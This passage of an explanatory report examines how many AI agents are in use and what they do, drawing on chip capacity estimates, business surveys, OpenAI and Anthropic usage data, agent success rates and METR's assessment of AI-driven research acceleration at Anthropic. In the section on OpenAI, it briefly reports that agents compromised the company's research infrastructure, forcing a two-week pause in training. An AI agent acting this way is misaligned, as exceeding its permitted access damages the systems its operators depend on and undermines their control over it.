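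Li derives the higher figure in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by combining chip sales with Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which rates how well chips perform at inference (running trained models). In outline, an estimate of this kind multiplies the number of chips of each type by the amount of agent work one chip can handle, then adds the results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart explain in the November 2026 *Epoch Brief* that Epoch built the index because inference can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so each unit of raw computing power supported about 80% more agent work than a year before.

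A test by Artificial Analysis suggests how widely chips can differ in the number of agents they run. It replays recorded sessions of real coding agents on a computer system, adding more agents until the system becomes too slow for users. On this test, NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for its GB300 system and 1.4 for the older H200. For the same electrical power, the newer system runs about 24 times as many agents. NVIDIA makes both and has an incentive to promote the newer one, but even a much smaller advantage would have a big effect on the total number of agents. By these figures, a data center with 100 of the older chips could run 140 agents. Adding ten of the new chips would raise that to 715, about five times as many.

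In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (October 2026) estimated the number of agents from a forecast of chip production. They count one continuously running session as one agent. The scarce component in AI chips is a special kind of fast memory, so they took projected shipments of that memory between 2025 and 2027, calculated how many GB300-type chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time weeks, so this corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, more than ten times the top of that range.

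These are upper limits, and actual use could be far lower. The same chips also train new models and run ordinary chatbots, and data centers may not be ready when the chips are. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. At their recent growth rate, they would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, a large share of those agents will never run.

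### Company totals and the billion-agent forecast

Companies that sell software for building agents usually count configured assistants. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that customers had created more than a million custom agents in one quarter with two of its products, SharePoint and Copilot Studio, 130% more than in the quarter before. That total may include many agents that were never used after they were created, because an employee can make one from a folder of documents in a few clicks. A count of active agents would be better, as long as the company says how much activity it requires and over what period. Even then, the count would not distinguish an assistant that answers one question a month from one that works all night.

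The most quoted forecast is from *1.3 Billion AI Agents by 2028* (2025), a short paper by the market research firm IDC that Microsoft sponsored and has often cited. Microsoft sells tools for managing large numbers of agents, so it benefits from a high forecast, although that doesn't make the forecast wrong. The forecast is for 2028, so it can't be judged yet. Checking whether it is on course would require a yearly count of agents across all vendors using the same definition, which neither GitHub's pull requests nor Microsoft's customer totals provide.

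The number of agents in use depends almost entirely on what counts as an agent. If each configured assistant counts, it would take about 32 million companies like the one that runs the online shop, which has 40, to reach 1.3 billion agents. That is not an absurd number for the whole world. If each process started in a month counts, it would take only 130,000 such companies, and the world may well have passed that point already. If only agents running at the same moment count, it would take more than 400 million. Li and Bye's estimate suggests that the chips produced through 2027 could not run 1.3 billion agents at once on the best models, though they could on a cheaper one.

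### Why business surveys disagree

Surveys ask companies whether they use agents, which avoids having to count them. The resulting adoption rates vary several-fold, sometimes within one survey. In 2025, Gartner, another market research firm, surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. Three quarters said their organisations were testing, introducing or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% said they were considering, testing or introducing fully autonomous agents.

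*The State of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 88% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. But only about 23% said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. No more than 10% said it was expanding its use of agents in any single part of the business, such as marketing or IT.

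The US Census Bureau's regular survey of a large sample of American businesses found far lower rates of use for AI of any kind. For two years the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks, and by autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the rate rose to about 17%. Hardly any of that increase can have come from companies that started using AI in those few weeks. An accountant's office that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

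Company size explains much of the remaining gap. The Census Bureau's headline rate gives every business the same weight, and most businesses are small. If 90 firms have five employees each, ten firms have 500 each, and only the large firms use AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large organisations, and people interested in AI are probably more willing to answer a consulting firm's questions about it. The Census figure is the better guide to American businesses in general. McKinsey's may be more accurate for large companies, which employ a big share of the workforce. Surveys of workers give different rates from both.

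Surveys of this type cannot show how fast the number of agents is growing, because a company that goes from one agent to 10,000 answers yes both times. A rate of 88% can rise by only 12 points, however much more the companies already using AI come to use it. The Census series can track the spread of AI to new firms, but only over periods in which the question stayed the same.

### Comparing the growth rates

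The strongest evidence of growth comes from organisations that counted the same thing at least twice using the same method. Converting their counts into doubling times makes it easier to compare growth across organisations and with METR's time horizons, which have recently doubled about every four months.

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-started pull requests (GitHub), March to September 2026 | 6-fold in 6 months | 2.3 months |
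| Pull requests with an agent as co-author (AI World), September 2025 to March 2026 | 6-fold in 6 months | 2.3 months |
| Capacity to run agents (Li), year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold in a year | 5.5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (You), since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |

The first two rows are good evidence that the use of coding agents has grown very fast, because GitHub and AI World counted different sets of projects and found the same growth rate. They don't measure the use of agents in law, sales or accounting, where nobody keeps a public record like GitHub's. In Stein's survey, software and IT accounted for 90% of tool downloads, so use could easily be growing fast in programming and still be very low elsewhere.

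The table also suggests that the growth in pull requests will have to slow down. Six-fold growth in six months is 36-fold growth in a year, about eight times the growth in the capacity to run agents. This can continue for a while, because coding agents can take over capacity from other uses and may need less computing per pull request as models become more efficient. But after two years at these rates, there would be about 1,300 times as many agent-started pull requests and only 21 times the capacity. Reviewers would reach their limit much sooner. At the same pace, agents would open about 660 million pull requests in March 2027 and nearly four billion the following September, and most would go unreviewed unless other agents did most of the checking.

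## What usage records show people delegate

Counting pull requests doesn't show how much work went into each one. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn more because they have records of what people asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Both companies have published research based on these records, but they also sell the agents, and outsiders can't check the results because the records are private. Other researchers have studied sessions with other agents, including some sessions that open-source developers made public.

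### How OpenAI estimates the size of a request

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex. All six authors work for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. They took a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and had GPT-5 mini, a small language model, read some of the conversations. The model estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do what the user asked without AI. The researchers told it to ignore waiting, approvals and the agent's own running time.

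In December 2025, 35.4% of active users sent at least one request that the model estimated would take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who sent a request of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that 80.6% of users made a request of more than 30 minutes in May, and calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

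These percentages describe each user's largest request of the month, so they make long tasks look more common than they are. If every user sent 50 requests a month, each with the same 0.6% chance of reaching eight hours, that would be enough to produce the 25.6% figure. Sending more requests would also raise the shares, but it can't explain the whole increase. On the same assumption of equal chances, sending 2.8 times as many requests of the same kind would raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%, but the eight-hour share only to about 6%, well short of 25.6%. Either users began to ask for larger pieces of work, or people with larger requests joined them.

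To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so they usually separate easy problems from hard ones. But the correlations don't show whether the estimated times are accurate, since doubling every estimate would leave them unchanged. Codeforces problems are also short puzzles, so the check is weak evidence about eight-hour requests.

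METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) provides a closer test. It used GPT-5 to estimate how long a person would need to do the work in coding sessions by METR's own staff. In the 34 cases where staff also made estimates, the model's were typically within a factor of two to three of theirs, and usually too high. If GPT-5 mini has a similar bias, many of the OpenAI requests it rated at eight hours would take a person three or four. The measured growth is more reliable than the level, because the same model rated the requests every month.

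OpenAI's measure also ignores whether the agent succeeded. METR told its model to count failed work as zero, but OpenAI had GPT-5 mini rate only what the user asked for. A request for a complete video game therefore counts as a very long task even if Codex produces a broken one.

### Individuals, companies and OpenAI's own staff

Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's staff. The table gives figures for early June 2026, except for the last row, which covers growth since August 2025. Output tokens are the small pieces of text that a model generates, and a skill is a set of saved instructions for repeated work.

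| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among users of Codex or ChatGPT | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from the two products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once during a week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a skill during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
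| Growth in users who are not developers | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |

If fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users used Codex (first row), and a quarter of those made an eight-hour request, then fewer than three in a thousand individual users delegated a task of that size in a month.

A few heavy users also account for much of the activity. The average engineer at an outside organisation generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but engineers as a group generated 88.3% of theirs with it. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Running time is similarly uneven inside OpenAI. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, about a third of an agent-workday, while employees at the 99th percentile ran agents for about 71 agent-hours a day, or nearly nine agent-workdays.

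OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and get training in how to use them. Johnston and colleagues present them as an early example of how other workplaces may look once limits, unfamiliarity and lack of training no longer hold back use. Adoption can be quick when an employer pushes for it. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. However, a company that makes AI agents also hires people who like using them, and much of its work is close to what agents do best, so other firms could remove every obstacle and still use agents less.

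The growth among non-developers is large partly because so few of them used Codex in August 2025. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (June 2026) reported that knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of more than five million weekly users, or roughly a million people, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. The Codex study classifies users by what they most often ask for, not by their job. A lawyer who mainly has Codex write scripts counts as a developer, so the study's growth figures show how Codex is spreading to work other than programming but may miss some of its spread to other professions.

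### How long agents run before a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise Claude Code. It measures the length of each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns grew much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

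At the time, METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours. A time horizon measures how long tasks take a human, while a turn's length is how long the agent runs, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, the typical turn is so short that few users can have been giving the agent work close to the hardest it could do. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and notes that turn lengths rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model.

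Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as a gradual build-up of trust. But the data cover only people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

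Users can approve actions automatically and still supervise the agent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Users who approve every step have less need to interrupt than those who let the agent run and have to stop it when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it.

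Anthropic can see individual tool calls, but not whole sessions, from agents that other companies build on its models. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, which involve more steps. People may still review the finished product, which these records would not show.

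### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each session and judged who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, and a typical session had about four prompts.

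In Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's terms, most of these sessions are closer to partial than full delegation. For the login bug, the developer would decide that passwords may end in a space but e-mail addresses may not, and the agent would find the function to change.

Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Users who knew more about the subject also got more from each prompt. Sessions that the model rated as expert had about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novice sessions. This pattern could be partly circular, since the model judged expertise from the same conversation, and a session that goes well can make its user look more competent.

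The product affects how much people delegate, even when the task is the same. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude Code with its chat and office products. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference in autonomy came from people delegating more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. The products also differed in autonomy among sessions that used the same model.

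Not all AI use is moving towards full delegation. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use increased slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both in its chatbot and among companies that build on its models. Collaborative use can increase overall even while agents take on larger tasks, because new users and new kinds of work keep changing the mix.

How much use counts as automation also depends on the definition. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated if the user contributes little to the task, which includes asking for an e-mail and then for a more casual version. A manager who asks for ten rounds of small changes could count as automating the e-mail, even though they might have written it faster themselves.

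### What the records leave out

A usage record usually ends with the session, before anyone has used the result. Anthropic looked for signs of success within the conversation, such as passing tests, saved code or a user's explicit approval. It found them in about 30% of sessions by people in software occupations and 26% of sessions by others. Among sessions that produced code, 89% and 88% met a looser standard, which counts partial success and doesn't require any of these signs. Anthropic says it cannot tell whether people later used the code or threw it away. The study also excludes agents that run inside automated systems without a user present, which probably do much of the most fully delegated work.

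Epoch AI avoids the first problem by looking at accepted work. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would have needed, without AI, to produce 7,524 merged pull requests in Codex's public code. On a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, their merged work would have taken such a developer more than 24 hours. This is stronger evidence than a long request because the project accepted the code, but it comes from a single project whose developers probably use agents more than most.

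Usage records also don't show what would have happened without the agent. METR asked one employee about eight pull requests written with AI help. The employee wouldn't otherwise have done 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated human time. Such work can be valuable, but it doesn't replace hours anyone would have worked.

Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's June report. Even within one occupation, a task's share of usage can differ widely from its share of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of researchers' Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their time. Session shares also don't show how much of a task AI does,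 because they leave out the work people still do without it.

### Why an hour of work is not an hour saved

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reported that 70.2% of Codex users had made a request "estimated to save more than an hour of human work". The study had estimated how long the work would take a person, not how much time the user saved. In the example below, the online shop's developer sends ten requests in a week, and a model estimates that each would take a person 60 minutes. The numbers are invented, but each step corresponds to a known problem with such estimates.

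| Step | Minutes left |
|---|---|
| Ten requests at 60 minutes each | 600 |
| The developer knows the code and would need only 40 minutes for each | 400 |
| Without AI, she would have done only six of the ten | 240 |
| Writing and checking the ten requests takes 10 minutes each | 140 |
| One of the six fails, and she does it by hand | 100 |

She has saved 100 minutes, a sixth of the original estimate, and has up to four extra pieces of work that she wanted less than the others. If each request had taken her 20 minutes of writing and checking, she would have saved nothing. The estimate can also be too low. An accountant who can't program might need two days to write a script that takes an experienced developer an hour, so an agent could save far more time than estimated, though the accountant might otherwise have done without the script.

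The time people spend checking AI output is easy to miss because much of it falls outside the conversation. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier study of chat conversations had not counted this time and so had probably overstated the gains. Checking can be a lot of work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

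METR estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided the estimated time a person would have needed to do the successful work without AI by the time the staff spent on it, and got ratios from about 1.5 to 13. It counted staff time only in ten-minute blocks in which the person had typed something, so a long stretch of reading would not count. METR asked several of the staff how much faster they had been, and all gave figures lower than the calculated ones. METR regards the ratios as soft upper limits on the real productivity gain.

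A high ratio on some tasks also produces a smaller gain over a whole day. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours, at four times the normal speed, and spends the other four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the researcher is at most 2.5 times as productive. That figure assumes all the extra code was worth having. If the researcher needs only as much code as four hours of unaided work would produce, the coding takes one hour and the whole day's work takes five instead of eight, a gain of 1.6 times.

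## Agents inside AI companies

An AI company can learn much more about how its own staff use agents than about how its customers do. It knows what its researchers delegate, can often find out whether the work succeeded, and can check whether its models are improving faster as a result. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' agents in September and November 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up research there.

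### Agent hours at OpenAI

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure includes subagents and agents running in parallel.

Spending has grown too. At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using $23,000 a day. OpenAI's August figures use the prices outside customers pay, so its own costs are presumably lower. It also counts anyone in the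 research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But an agent-workday measures running time, so eight hours spent on an experiment nobody needs would also count as one.

According to OpenAI's data, agents at the company mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August they also did much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where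 people now ask those questions instead. Better infrastructure could explain some of the decline, but agents seem to have taken over work that colleagues used to do.

OpenAI has also lost research time because of agents. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays doesn't account for this lost time.

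### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure how often agents succeed, OpenAI uses an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort researchers' sessions by outcome. The company groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

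OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, a second report with the same main title, updated the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task matters even more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs trained models for users. At those rates, agents would succeed on 52% of a researcher's requests if they were split equally between the two types, and 68% if four fifths were for monitoring. A single success rate for "AI research" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks people asked for.

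OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so the overall success rate can understate how much agents have improved. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in March, and 80% and 30% in October. If hard tasks grow from a fifth of all requests to three fifths, the overall success rate is 50% in both months, even though the agents got better at both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn which tasks agents fail at and may stop delegating them.

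Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could also make the agents look better than they are, because sessions with a clear result, such as a passing test, probably involved better-defined tasks.

However, these rates leave out successes that needed human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone were less than half of their successes, so they completed more than 70% with or without help. The 35% figure is the right one for full delegation, but a researcher who checks on the agent from time to time can expect a rate closer to the higher figure.

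Anthropic has reported a higher figure for its own coding work. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least-specified tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic counts a session as a success even when an engineer stepped in, its agents could be about as good as OpenAI's.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

These success rates are low for models that METR credits with horizons of many hours. In an essay published three days after OpenAI's November report, Naam argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do in practice. Naam compares 80% horizons from METR's data, extended to newer models through their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with 80% horizons from agents' performance on a company's own work. For the same models, the METR-based horizon is 33 times as long as the company-based one at OpenAI and 41 times as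 long at Google. The Google figure is based on the company's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

Naam also estimates that the best models on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam says the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in forecasters' extrapolations.

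OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, so the two rates for each month can be used to fit it. The fit places tasks at the geometric midpoint of each length range, which is 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

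The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his method doesn't explain the low internal figure. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed because the fitted curve became flatter. It is also less reliable than the 50% horizon because it is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours to 15-minute tasks. Naam's claim that progress is slow therefore depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

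Naam's essay ends with replies to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. The 33-fold gap does depend on horizons that METR never measured. GPT-6 Astra allows a more direct comparison, because its 50% horizon in METR's November update is reportedly about a working week. At 40 hours, that is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. This gap is smaller than Naam's but still very large, and it may be even smaller if OpenAI's researchers were also using weaker models in October.

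Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that can't explain the 18-fold gap, because GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model.

The third objection, that some of the researchers' tasks were impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask for a result that the data don't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41% instead of 46% and 35%. The 50% horizon would rise to about three and a half hours, and the 80% horizon would double to 33 minutes. The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks because an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of them all.

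The two horizons may also be based on different measures of human time. METR's times come from people new to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, the same task could count as one hour at OpenAI and ten hours at METR. That alone could explain most of an 18-fold gap.

How human help is counted also matters. Counting only unaided successes at OpenAI would match METR's tests, where agents work alone, but it could count a researcher's omission as a failure by the agent. METR writes complete instructions, whereas a researcher may leave something out of a request and supply it later.

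For these reasons, the 33-fold gap shows that METR's horizons are a poor guide to what an employee can delegate, not that they are 33 times too long for METR's own tasks. An OpenAI researcher who wants an 80% chance of getting finished work without stepping in should probably delegate tasks that take minutes, even if the agent's horizon on METR's tasks is many hours.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

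METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

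METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

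When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling much more than the second.

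The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the pace of improvement. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI isn't necessarily the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

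Outsiders can't check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and which conclusions depended on the removed material. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers who accept these conclusions are therefore relying largely on METR's judgment, although METR could see the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

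Whether the figure is above or below two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The later estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already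 crossed the threshold.

News coverage tended to omit the restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate provide little evidence of a model's ability to choose a research question, and progress on open-ended work could be slower.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

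Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Even if every line were as useful as before, research would not go eight times as fast.

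OpenAI gives two reasons for this. First, as agents take over some steps of research, the steps that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly limit how fast the work goes. People still have to decide whether a new training method is worth testing and whether the results justify using it in an expensive training run. The second reason is the supply of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Researchers also learn less from additional experiments if they have already run the most promising ones.

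Researchers' response to OpenAI's security restrictions in August suggests that compute is scarce. In the week after the company limited where researchers could run its Astra model, the analyzed reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, so a shortage of compute was probably limiting at least some of their work.

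Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, using the pace of progress to infer how much AI has sped up researchers. She argues that if Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

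Models improve because companies train them with more compute and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three from better methods, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. If better methods had contributed two thirds of past progress, that research would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

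Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

pace of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute is unchanged, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Ten times the labour here means every researcher does ten days of work in one day, including the thinking and the meetings. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate.

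Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result but only weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models at the time were making staff even four times as fast in this sense. The models have improved since then, but a rise from under four times to ten or more would be very quick.

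Cotra's calculation is sensitive to the assumption about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a slightly different formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, tripling the pace of new methods takes 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only three times as much if compute also triples.

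On Tadepalli's account, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, rather than METR's 80%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of 80% is 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use to test ideas. But he infers the increase in that compute from Anthropic's incentives, and Anthropic might not have been able to get enough chips.

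The two accounts lead to different predictions about how much agents will speed up research elsewhere. Cotra's implies that a company could double its progress with agents alone if they make its researchers about ten times as fast. Tadepalli's implies a much smaller gain for a company that buys the agents but can't expand its experiments.

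## Field experiments and company data on software work

To isolate the effect of AI on output, researchers compare developers or firms that use it with similar ones that don't. They need this comparison because other changes can also raise output. At Anthropic, for example, much else changed while its engineers' code output grew eightfold.

Randomized trials give the cleanest comparison because chance decides who uses AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments in which AI raised developers' output by 26% on average, with larger gains for people who were new to their jobs. But those experiments tested code completion and chat, not agents. They also measured output with counts such as pull requests, which can rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

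### METR's trial of early 2025

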